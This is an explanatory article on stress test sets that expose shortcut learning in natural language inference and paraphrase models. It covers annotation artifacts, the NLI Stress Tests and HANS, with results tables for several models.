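# Stress test sets for detecting shortcuts in natural language inference and paraphrase models

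## Inference and paraphrase tasks, and how a test set can expose a shortcut

A stress test set, or challenge set, is a test set containing cases where a particular weakness of a language-processing model leads to errors. The weakness is usually a shortcut, a decision rule based on a surface cue such as the number of words two sentences share. A shortcut is often right on the training data but isn't a valid way to do the task. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of methods for finding faults in inference models and data, traces the term "stress test" in this field to *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* by Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018). They took it from engineering, where testers push a system past its normal operating load to see where it fails. Most of the work concerns two tasks, inference and paraphrase, in which a model compares a pair of sentences.

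### The two tasks

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment if the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction if it is false, and neutral if the premise doesn't determine which. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates all three labels with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." This premise entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch" and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

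The labels are based on everyday judgement rather than formal proof, so they depend partly on convention. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if they describe the same event, and are neutral if they may describe different ones. Some stress test sets avoid this problem by merging contradiction and neutral into a single label, non-entailment.

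Paraphrase identification means deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning, which is roughly entailment in both directions. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) give the example that "Flights from New York to Florida" is a paraphrase of "Flights to Florida from NYC" but not of "Flights from Florida to New York". Models are usually trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which contains about 400,000 pairs of questions, each with a yes-or-no label.

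### Where the cues come from

Two large datasets dominate research on NLI, and crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) wrote half the sentences in each. For the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), Bowman and colleagues showed about 2,500 workers photo captions and asked for three sentences per caption: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used much the same procedure for MultiNLI (MNLI), with premises from ten kinds of writing and speech, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls. MNLI has 392,702 training pairs.

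The procedure is cheap and guarantees equal numbers of the three labels. But workers who write false sentences on request, one after another, fall into habits.

Two groups measured the effect in 2018 by training classifiers on hypotheses alone, without the premises. If the hypotheses contained no clues to the label, such a classifier could do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 34% of the time on SNLI and 35% on MNLI. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% and 52.3% on MNLI's two test sets. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network that scored 69.0% on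 SNLI and 55.5% and 55.2% on MNLI's two development sets.

The weakness varies by dataset. On four of the ten datasets Poliak and colleagues tested, their classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label, but on SNLI it scored twice that baseline. It has also persisted over time. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports that an even simpler classifier scores 54.3% on MNLI, and similar cues appear in items newly written in MNLI's style.

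To find the words responsible, Poliak and colleagues estimated the probability of a label *l* given that the hypothesis contains a word *w*:

p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*)

In one count of SNLI sentences, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always with the label contradiction. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, probably because photo captions mostly describe people doing things, and the quickest way to contradict any activity is to say the person is sleeping.

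Gururangan and colleagues found other similar habits. Workers wrote entailed sentences by making the premise vaguer ("animal" for "dog", "some" for an exact number), and neutral ones by adding a purpose or a cause. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. SNLI's workers saw the dog example quoted above, which contains "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick", and all three fit patterns that later proved typical of their labels. There are many such cues, but even the most telling words are fairly rare, so each one gives away the label in only a small share of examples.

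Researchers have studied negation more than any other cue. Williams and colleagues reported that 48% of the MNLI development pairs containing negation are contradictions, while the most common label overall has a share of about 35%. The link is much stronger under a narrower definition of negation. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) sorts MNLI into six groups by label and by whether certain negation words are present, and *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) gives counts for those groups. Of the 14,671 training pairs with a negation word, 11,158 (76%) are contradictions. Pairs with these words make up only 7% of the training data, while the broader definition of Williams and colleagues covers 31% of the development pairs. This difference in breadth probably explains most of the gap between 48% and 76%.

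Other cues depend on the relation between the two sentences, so a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect them. The most important for stress testing is lexical overlap, the share of words that the sentences have in common. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. If the labels are equally common, such a hypothesis is therefore an entailment roughly 95% of the time. QQP has a similar bias, even though its questions were not written for the dataset. Zhang and colleagues report that only about 1,000 of its question pairs use exactly the same words, and that 80% of those are paraphrases.

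Gururangan and colleagues point out that every one of these examples can have a correct label; the problem is how the examples are distributed across the dataset. A high hypothesis-only score is evidence of this problem in the dataset, but it doesn't by itself show that a model given both sentences relies on the same cues. Some of these cues are also legitimate, because they reflect facts about the world rather than accidents of wording. Poliak and colleagues found, for example, that their classifier could correctly classify experts as sentient and a campaign as not sentient without seeing any premise.

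### Why an ordinary test set does not show the problem

The normal way to evaluate a classifier is to collect one dataset and hold out part of it for testing. The test examples then follow the same probability distribution as the training examples. Du, He and colleagues (2022) observe in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* that the two sets also share the same biases. A shortcut that works in training therefore works on the test set too.

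In the training part, 76.1% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 76.6% in the test part. The rule "negation means contradiction" therefore works just as well on sentences the model has never seen, and the test score would not reveal that a model relies on it. Only 2,034 of the 123,712 test pairs have a negation word and a label other than contradiction, so a model that got all of them wrong and everything else right would still score 98.4%.

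Changing the subject matter of the test set does little to expose the shortcut. MNLI has a second test set, called "mismatched", whose premises come from five kinds of text that are absent from the training data. The hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues scored 52.3% on it, against 53.9% on the matched set. This is expected, because the cues come from how workers write hypotheses, which did not change for the mismatched set.

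*How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020) goes further and argues that this style of evaluation actively favours models that are good at capturing the statistical patterns of a particular dataset. This claim about the direction of a whole field is hard to test, but it is hard to dispute the narrower point that a test cannot distinguish a cue-based solution from an inference-based one if both earn the same score.

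Gururangan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by splitting the existing test sets in two. They called an example Easy if their hypothesis-only classifier labelled it correctly and Hard if it did not. They then ran three strong NLI models of the time on both parts. The best of the three scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part; on MNLI's matched test set, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

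The gap is large, but it is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it may seem, because the Hard examples are those that one classifier got wrong. They may be more difficult for other reasons, such as vaguer wording or rarer vocabulary, so even a model with no shortcuts might do worse on them. Filtering can also create new cues, as Gururangan and colleagues mention. If the contradictions that contain "no" are removed, the word then occurs mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue against contradiction. A more precise test needs examples on which a specific shortcut predicts a specific wrong answer.

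### Scoring the two halves separately

One shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Given the premise "The nurse who helped the pilot smiled", this shortcut gives the right answer for the hypothesis "The nurse smiled", which does follow, so the example is cue-consistent. The hypothesis "The pilot smiled" also uses only words from the premise, but it does not follow. The shortcut gives the wrong answer here, so this example is cue-inconsistent.

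Suppose a test set has 100 pairs of each kind and two possible labels, entailment and non-entailment. Four imaginary classifiers would have the following expected scores.

| Classifier | Cue-consistent half | Cue-inconsistent half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the shortcut | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Compares the meanings, but errs on 30% of pairs | 70% | 70% | 70% |
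| Follows the shortcut on 40% of pairs, otherwise as in the row above | 82% | 42% | 62% |

The total score is nearly useless here because a classifier that follows a rigid rule and one that guesses at random both get 50%. Their scores on the separate halves differ, so a stress test of this design has to report the score on each half.

The last row follows from simple algebra. Let *s* be the share of pairs on which a model applies the shortcut, and *q* its accuracy on the rest. The model scores *s* + (1 − *s*)*q* on the cue-consistent half, where the shortcut is always right, and (1 − *s*)*q* on the cue-inconsistent half, where it is always wrong. The difference is *s*, whatever the value of *q*. Real models do not switch so neatly between two procedures, but the calculation shows why a gap between the halves indicates reliance on the cue rather than general competence, which moves both scores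 together.

The scores on the two halves also help distinguish a shortcut from mere difficulty. Sentences that are too hard for a model pull its scores on both halves towards 50%, but should not push them lower, since guessing is right half the time. A score close to 0% requires a rule that is systematically wrong. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) gave crowd workers part of HANS, their set of template sentences for three word-overlap shortcuts. The workers found the sentences fairly hard, but about equally so in both halves, scoring 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the others.

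A gap between the halves can have more than one explanation. In the nurse example, every cue-consistent pair is an entailment and every cue-inconsistent pair is not, so a model that always answered entailment would also score 100% and 0%. Such a model would get only about 35% on the ordinary MNLI test set, so high accuracy there together with a wide gap on the stress test makes a blanket preference for one label unlikely. The exact rule remains uncertain. A model might respond to shared words in any order, or only to an unbroken run of them, and "The pilot smiled" fits both descriptions. A result of 100% and 0% therefore shows only that the model behaves as the shortcut predicts on these examples.

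### Making the examples, and what robustness means

Cue-inconsistent pairs are rare in ordinary data, so researchers have to make them and know the right label for each. McCoy and colleagues fill the slots in sentence templates with words from lists, and the template determines the label. Naik and colleagues mostly alter existing examples by a fixed rule whose effect on the label is known, such as adding a statement that is always true. For PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with largely the same words in a different order, Zhang and colleagues generated the pairs with a program and had five people label each one.

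From here on, a model is called robust if it keeps its accuracy when the cues change but the task does not. Robustness is always relative to a particular cue, so a model may ignore lexical overlap but still predict contradiction whenever a sentence contains "nobody". Robustness also differs from accuracy. The classifier in the table that scores 70% on both halves is robust to overlap, yet it is wrong 30% of the time. The requirement that the task stay the same is as important as the change in cues. If altering a sentence changes the correct answer but the test set keeps the old label, a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong.

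## The NLI Stress Tests: altering existing examples by rule

Naik and colleagues decided what to test by reading the mistakes of Nie and Bansal's model, the most accurate sentence encoder on MNLI in 2017. A sentence encoder converts each sentence in a pair into a fixed-length list of numbers and chooses a label by comparing the two lists. The researchers took 100 pairs that the model had got wrong from each of MNLI's two development sets, matched and mismatched, and sorted them by apparent cause.

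Word overlap was the most common cause of error, at 29% of the matched sample. The model answered "entailment" for unrelated sentences that share many words, and "neutral" for entailed hypotheses that share few. In another 13%, a negation word seems to have led the model to answer "contradiction". For example, one premise describes dwindling enthusiasm for the Broadway production of *The Lion King*. The hypothesis that the show "is no longer enthusiastically attended" follows from it, but the model answered "contradiction". Missing world knowledge accounted for 12% of the errors, ambiguity for 6%, antonyms for 5% and numbers for 4%. Bad grammar and premises much longer than their hypotheses accounted for 3% each. Naik and colleagues could find no cause for 26%.

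These causes are guesses, since a model may get a pair with many shared words wrong for some other reason. Generating many examples of one kind can test such a guess, and other researchers can run the same test on a new model without reading its errors by hand. Naik and colleagues built six sets, for categories that make up 57% of the matched sample. They left out world knowledge, because examples of it are hard to generate automatically, and ambiguity, because they thought no model could reasonably handle it. They kept only misspellings from the grammar category.

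### Antonyms, numbers and misspellings

The antonym set starts from single sentences in the MNLI development sets. For each adjective and noun, a program first chooses the word's sense, because the opposite of "light" depends on whether it refers to weight or colour. It uses the Lesk algorithm, which picks the dictionary sense whose definition shares the most words with the surrounding text. The program then takes an antonym from WordNet, a database of English word senses and the relations between them. The original and altered sentences form a new pair labelled contradiction. For example, "I love the Cinderella story" becomes "I hate the Cinderella story", presumably because the program took "love" for a noun. The procedure gave 1,561 pairs from the matched set and 1,734 from the mismatched one.

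Replacing a word with its antonym does not always produce a contradiction. Naik and colleagues mention a line of conversation, "They can change the tone of people's voice yes", in which the program replaced "yes" with "no". They therefore gave 100 random pairs to three annotators. A majority labeled 86% of the pairs as contradictions and judged 87% grammatical. With a sample of 100, the true share of correct labels could be about seven points higher or lower.

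MNLI contains few quantities, so the premises of the numerical set come from AQuA-RAT, a collection of algebra word problems with worked solutions. Naik and colleagues discarded the harder problems, split the rest into sentences and kept those that contain both a number and a named person, place or organisation. That left about 2,500 premises. One of them states that Tim has 350 pounds of cement in bags of various sizes, and the rules turn it into three pairs:

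- For entailment, the program changes a number and puts "less than" or "more than" in front of it, whichever makes the result true. The hypothesis becomes that Tim has less than 750 pounds.
- For contradiction, it either changes a number or puts "less than" or "more than" before the original one, as in "more than 350 pounds".
- For neutral, it swaps the two sentences of the entailed pair. If Tim has less than 750 pounds, he may or may not have 350.

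The contradiction rule assumes that the numbers are exact. Otherwise "Tim has 300 pounds" would not contradict a premise that he has 350 pounds of cement, because someone who owns 350 pounds also owns 300. Most readers seem to take the numbers as exact, since at least two of three annotators agreed with the program's label on 91% of 100 samples. They also rated 98% as trivial arithmetic for a person. The finished set has 7,596 pairs.

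To make the spelling set, the program picks one word of the hypothesis at random and either swaps two adjacent letters ("teh") or replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("contractimg"). The example keeps its original label because the typo doesn't change the meaning.

### Why an appended tautology keeps the label

For the other three sets, Naik and colleagues adapted an idea from reading comprehension. Jia and Liang had shown in 2017 that question-answering systems often fail when a distracting sentence follows the passage. In NLI, an added sentence can change the right answer, because new information in a hypothesis may not follow from the premise. Adding a tautology, which is true in every possible situation, avoids this problem.

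Let *p* be the premise, *h* the hypothesis and *T* a tautology. Because *T* is always true, "*h* and *T*" is true in exactly the same situations as *h*, and "*p* and *T*" in the same situations as *p*. The label is entailment if *h* is true in every situation where *p* is true, contradiction if it is true in none of them, and neutral if it is true in some but not all. Adding "and *T*" to either the hypothesis or the premise therefore doesn't change the label.

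Take an MNLI pair with the label entailment. The premise is "We're going to try something different this morning, said Jon" and the hypothesis is "Jon decided to try a new approach". The three sets alter it as follows:

- In the word overlap set, the hypothesis becomes "Jon decided to try a new approach and true is true".
- In the negation set, it becomes "Jon decided to try a new approach and false is not true".
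- In the length mismatch set, the hypothesis stays the same and the premise gains "and true is true" five times over.

If Jon decided to try a new approach, each longer version is also true, so all three pairs are still entailments. Naik and colleagues altered every pair in the development sets in this way and counted how often a model still gave the original label.

The argument covers truth and falsity, but people also look for the reason something was said, so a pointless clause might confuse them. Naik and colleagues therefore asked three annotators to label altered pairs. The annotators' answers matched the original labels on 91% of the word overlap sample and 85% of the length mismatch sample, which Naik and colleagues considered similar to the agreement in earlier annotation work. They reported no agreement figure for the negation set.

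### How models scored

Naik and colleagues tested six sentence encoders, including a bag-of-words model that ignores word order. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) later ran the same sets on BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*. These three models were first trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, then fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task) on MNLI. Unlike sentence encoders, they process the premise and hypothesis together. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the matched version of any set that has two versions.

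| Model | MNLI | Antonyms | Numbers | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal's encoder | 74.2 | 15.1 | 21.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 |
| Character-based ensemble | 73.7 | 11.6 | 30.3 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 66.6 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
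| Simple recurrent encoder | 70.2 | 13.2 | 31.3 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 65.0 |
| Bag of words | 63.5 | 6.3 | 30.3 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 64.6 | 56.8 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 79.5 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 74.7 | 63.9 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 85.3 |

Nie and Bansal's encoder, the best of the six early models on ordinary MNLI, scored the lowest of all on negation, word overlap and spelling. This may be partly because the test categories were drawn from its errors. The newer models nearly solved length mismatch and lost 5 to 7 points to misspellings, but they still lost around 30 points when the phrase "and false is not true" was appended.

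More training data helped on some tests more than others. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports results for the same three kinds of model after training on several NLI datasets. Most scored in the 80s on antonyms, length mismatch and spelling, but all scored between 60% and 65% on negation and between 61% and 69% on word overlap. Large language models that see only eight worked examples in a prompt do better on the Stress Tests as a whole. Honda and Oka (2025) report 78% for GPT-4o and 84% for Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*.

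### What the low scores measure

The antonym scores are the easiest to interpret when they are low. Each pair differs in a single word, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever most words match will get almost every pair wrong. Five of the six early models scored between 6% and 15%, below the 33% expected from random guessing, so they must have been making a systematic error, probably by relying on word overlap. High scores are harder to interpret because every pair is labeled contradiction. A model that answered "contradiction" to everything would score 100%, and the set has no pairs where word overlap points to the right answer to use for comparison.

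On the numerical set, all six early models also scored below the 33% that a model would get by always giving the same answer. The rules used to build this set add their own cues, such as the position of "more than", which matter once a model is trained on the set.

The name of the word overlap set is misleading, because the appended clause lowers the overlap between premise and hypothesis. In the pair about Jon, three of the hypothesis's seven words (43%) also occur in the premise. Adding "and true is true" makes it three of eleven (27%). *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019), which later used these sets for retraining experiments, nevertheless describes this one as exploiting models' sensitivity to high overlap. The set can expose a model that answers "neutral" when few words match, but it does not test the more familiar error of answering "entailment" when many do. The antonym and numerical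 sets come closer to testing that, although Naik and colleagues designed them for other purposes.

Accuracy on the negation set similarly cannot separate two effects. If models treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, adding it to every example should produce many false "contradiction" answers. The appended clause also lowers word overlap, which should produce false "neutral" answers. Each label covers about a third of the set, so a model that always answered "contradiction" would score about 33%, as would one that always answered "neutral".

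The word overlap set can serve as a control for the negation set, because its tautology has almost the same form but no negation. Nie and Bansal's encoder lost 27.0 points when "and true is true" followed the hypothesis and 34.7 when "and false is not true" did. Only the 7.7-point difference can be due to the negation, and even that may partly reflect the extra word or the word "false". The tautology without negation accounts for more than 60% of the loss on the negation set for eight of the nine models in the table, and for half of it for the bag-of-words model.

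It is less clear whether lost overlap is the cause, and the evidence from the newer models conflicts. Aspillaga and colleagues found that 93% of the errors the negation set added for BERT, and 91% of those it added for XLNet, were entailments labelled neutral, as expected if lost overlap were the cause. For RoBERTa, 85% of the added errors were neutral pairs labelled entailment, which neither lower overlap nor a link between "not" and contradiction would produce.

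Aspillaga and colleagues also repeated "and true is true" between one and five times, in either the premise or the hypothesis. A single copy in the hypothesis lowered XLNet's accuracy by about 20 points, but accuracy rose again with further copies and was almost back to normal with five. Lost overlap does not easily explain this, because each copy lowers the share of matching words further. In the pair about Jon, five copies would reduce it to 11%. Perhaps the model treats a single copy as another claim that the premise should support, and five as noise, but the experiment did not test this.

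Adding the copies to the premise did not lower XLNet's accuracy, whereas the early encoders lost between 10 and 26 points on the length mismatch set. A more likely reason than word overlap is that a sentence encoder has to fit twenty words of filler into the same fixed-length list of numbers as the content, which leaves a less precise record of the premise. Overlap cannot be the reason if it means the share of hypothesis words found in the premise, because extra words in the premise don't reduce that share.

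The negation set also tests little of what it means to understand negation. Its "not" never affects the right answer, so a model could ignore every "not" in English and still pass. Hossain and colleagues built a benchmark that such a model would fail. As *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) describes it, they took 500 pairs from each of three NLI datasets, negated the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, and had people label the results. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) describes the resulting 4,500 pairs as ones in which the negation is essential to the right answer.

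### Whether tautologies are a fair test

Naik and colleagues raise the objection that people don't end sentences with "and true is true", citing the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect each remark to have a purpose. They answer that people reading the altered pairs mostly gave the original label, and that only two of 100 altered examples were ungrammatical, for reasons unrelated to the tautology. This is a good answer for the word overlap set, where annotators agreed with 91% of the labels and every early model scored below 60%. It is weaker for the negation set, which has no agreement figure and on which nearly every model did worse still. That set's tautology, "false is not true", also takes a little more thought than "true is true".

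In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) called the stress test examples "more artificial, and maybe less meaningful" than the template sentences of HANS, and also found them less informative. Averaged over the antonym, tautology and spelling sets, their five models scored between 68% and 77%, in roughly the same order as on MNLI, and all five had trouble with the same categories. Chien and Kalita still held that a robust system should recognise irrelevant information, including tautologies.

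The tautology leaves the task unchanged, so a model that changes a correct answer because of it is not robust to it, however odd the sentence looks. But the model isn't necessarily relying on a shortcut. MNLI contains nothing like these clauses, and the model may get them wrong simply because they are unfamiliar. The retraining experiments in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* fit this reading, since a small number of altered examples was enough to remove the gap on both the word overlap and the negation set. Aspillaga and colleagues warn that some of their tests are far harsher than anything a model would meet in use, and suggest treating the measured losses as an upper limit.

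The position of the tautology may matter as much as its strangeness. In *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025) put statements such as "True is not false" in front of logic problems, adding to the given information without changing the conclusion. The average accuracy of prompted models barely changed as long as they reasoned in ordinary language. XLNet had likewise been unaffected by tautologies in the premise.

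## HANS: template sentences for three word-overlap shortcuts

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy and colleagues published in 2019, consists entirely of pairs in which every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of them. The NLI Stress Tests are of little use for studying how a model handles such pairs, because adding a tautology to the hypothesis lowers the share of matching words.

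The set targets three shortcuts, which McCoy and colleagues call heuristics. Each is a rule for when to answer "entailment":

- Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up only of words from the premise.
- Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken run of its own words.
- Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails any of its constituents. A constituent is a group of words that forms a complete unit in the grammatical structure of the sentence, such as a whole clause.

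All three rules are often right, and all three can fail:

| Heuristic | A case where it is right | A case where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" entails "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced" |
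| Constituent | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" entails "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not entail "The actor slept" |

The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, because a constituent is always an unbroken run of words. The subsequence heuristic is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic, because an unbroken run of the premise's words contains only words from the premise. The reverse doesn't hold. For example, "The lawyer danced" is an unbroken run in the sentence about the senator, but it isn't a constituent, because "the lawyer" belongs to the phrase "near the lawyer" and "danced" goes with "the senator".

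### Why a model trained on MNLI might learn them

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs to which each rule applies. Because the rules are nested, the counts for lexical overlap include those for subsequences, which include those for constituents. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | How often a follower is right |
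|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 94.7% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5% |

A model that answered "entailment" for every pair with complete overlap would get only 261 of the 392,702 training pairs wrong (less than 0.1%), so training does little to correct this shortcut.

Even those 261 pairs are weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by learning a second shortcut, that a negation in the premise alone means contradiction, and still apply the first rule to everything else. The other 128 pairs lack this negation cue, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

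The imbalance probably comes from the way workers wrote the sentences. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, suggest that reusing the premise's words was the easiest way to write an entailed sentence. McCoy and colleagues expect the same imbalance in any NLI dataset that crowd workers write this way.

Complete overlap is rare, at 2,419 pairs or 0.6% of the training set, so models seem unlikely to learn the rule from these pairs alone. The many pairs that share most but not all of their words probably contribute too.

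A second reason McCoy and colleagues expected the shortcuts is that each one suits a type of model. A model that ignores word order can compare only the words, so lexical overlap is an obvious rule for it. A model that reads from left to right might come to rely on unbroken runs of words, and one that works from a parse tree might rely on constituents.

### From a template to 30,000 pairs

One of the templates for the subsequence heuristic has the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" and the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. A program turns it into an example as follows:

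1. It picks a word for each slot from a list, for instance "lawyer" for N₁, "by" for P, "actor" for N₂ and "ran" for V.
2. It fills in the premise, "The lawyer by the actor ran", where "by" means "next to".
3. It fills in the hypothesis with the same noun and verb, "The actor ran".
4. It attaches the label non-entailment, which is the same for every pair from this template. Whatever the words are, the first noun is the subject of the verb, and the premise leaves open whether the second one did the same thing.

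Each heuristic has ten templates, five for which it gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one. Most templates have several variants. For example, a relative clause may modify the subject in one variant and the object in another. Each template has 1,000 pairs, for a total of 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 in all.

McCoy and colleagues added three controls, each of which rules out a different explanation for a model's answers. The first is for plausibility, and it requires every noun in the core vocabulary to make sense as the subject of every verb and the object of every transitive verb. Lawyers, actors and judges, for example, can all call, see or help one another. If the set instead paired "The student read the book" with the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could use the fact that books don't read to reject the hypothesis.

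The second control restricts which verbs the templates use. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but to recognize this a model must have learned that a whole clause can follow "believed". The test would be unfair if the training data contained the verb only in sentences like "I believed the man", so McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each of the relevant constructions.

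The third control prevents the three sets from overlapping. In the lexical overlap set, the hypothesis is never an unbroken run of the premise's words, and in the subsequence set it is never a constituent of the premise. A model that wrongly answers "entailment" on the constituent set could be following any of the three rules, since all of them apply there. On the lexical overlap set, only the lexical overlap rule applies, so the same error is evidence that the model follows that rule.

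### Two labels instead of three

Like some other sets, HANS merges contradiction and neutral into non-entailment, because some pairs could reasonably take either label. In one passive example, the premise is "The actor was helped by the judge" and the hypothesis is "The actor helped the judge". The pair could be neutral, since the two may have helped each other, or a contradiction, since a reader would normally assume that the help went one way. In both cases the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, and HANS only tests whether a model recognizes that.

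A model trained on MNLI produces three labels. McCoy and colleagues took the label with the highest probability, then counted both contradiction and neutral as non-entailment. Adding those two probabilities before choosing a label can change the answer. For example, a model that gives 40% to entailment, 35% to neutral and 25% to contradiction answers "entailment" under the first method and "non-entailment" under the second. The choice made little difference because the models nearly always gave more than half of the probability to one label. Training the models on two labels also gave similar results.

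Merging the neutral and contradiction labels into non-entailment changes the score expected from guessing. As Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) point out in *Generalization in NLI*, a model that picks one of three labels at random will predict non-entailment more often than entailment. It would be right on about 67% of the non-entailed pairs and 33% of the entailed ones. A very low score on the non-entailed pairs is therefore further below chance than the usual 50% baseline suggests.

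### How four models scored

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words between the two sentences without using their order. ESIM processes each sentence as a sequence, and SPINN builds each sentence's meaning along a parse tree supplied as input. The fourth, BERT-base, was the only one pretrained on a large amount of other text. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

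| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models predicted "entailment" almost every time. DA doesn't receive word order, so on some templates it can't distinguish the two sentences, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", and processes them as if they were identical. ESIM receives word order, but its scores are no better.

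SPINN, the model with access to grammar, answered "non-entailment" on 11% of the constituent pairs where that was right, but also on 7% of those where it was wrong. Most of its advantage may therefore be a slightly greater tendency to answer "non-entailment" to anything. This weakens the case for McCoy and colleagues' interpretation of the 11% as a sign that MNLI contains some evidence against the shortcuts. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that, for all three heuristics, later models that did better on the non-entailed half also tended to do worse on the entailed half. Those that avoided the constituent heuristic tended to have low accuracy on MNLI, and the paper conjectures that they had failed to learn grammar rather than learned to reason better. SPINN likewise had the lowest MNLI score of the four models McCoy and colleagues tested.

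BERT separated the two halves more clearly. On the lexical overlap set it answered "non-entailment" for 16% of the non-entailed pairs and 5% of the entailed ones. Its successes came from a few templates:

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | 0% |
| Overlap | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The doctors saw the manager | 25% |
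| Overlap | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw | The banker called the tourists | 18% |
| Overlap | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists | The presidents saw the tourists | 39% |
| Overlap | The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | 0% |
| Subsequence | The managers heard the secretary resigned | The managers heard the secretary | 2% |
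| Subsequence | The managers near the scientist shouted | The scientist shouted | 6% |
| Subsequence | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor | The senator saw the actor | 1% |
| Subsequence | The senators paid in the office danced | The senators paid in the office | 0% |
| Subsequence | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived | The actors presented the doctors | 10% |
| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor | The senators ran | 50% |
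| Constituent | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned | The doctors resigned | 0% |
| Constituent | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker | The lawyer saw the banker | 22% |
| Constituent | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author | The athletes saw the author | 1% |
| Constituent | Probably the artists saw the authors | The artists saw the authors | 8% |

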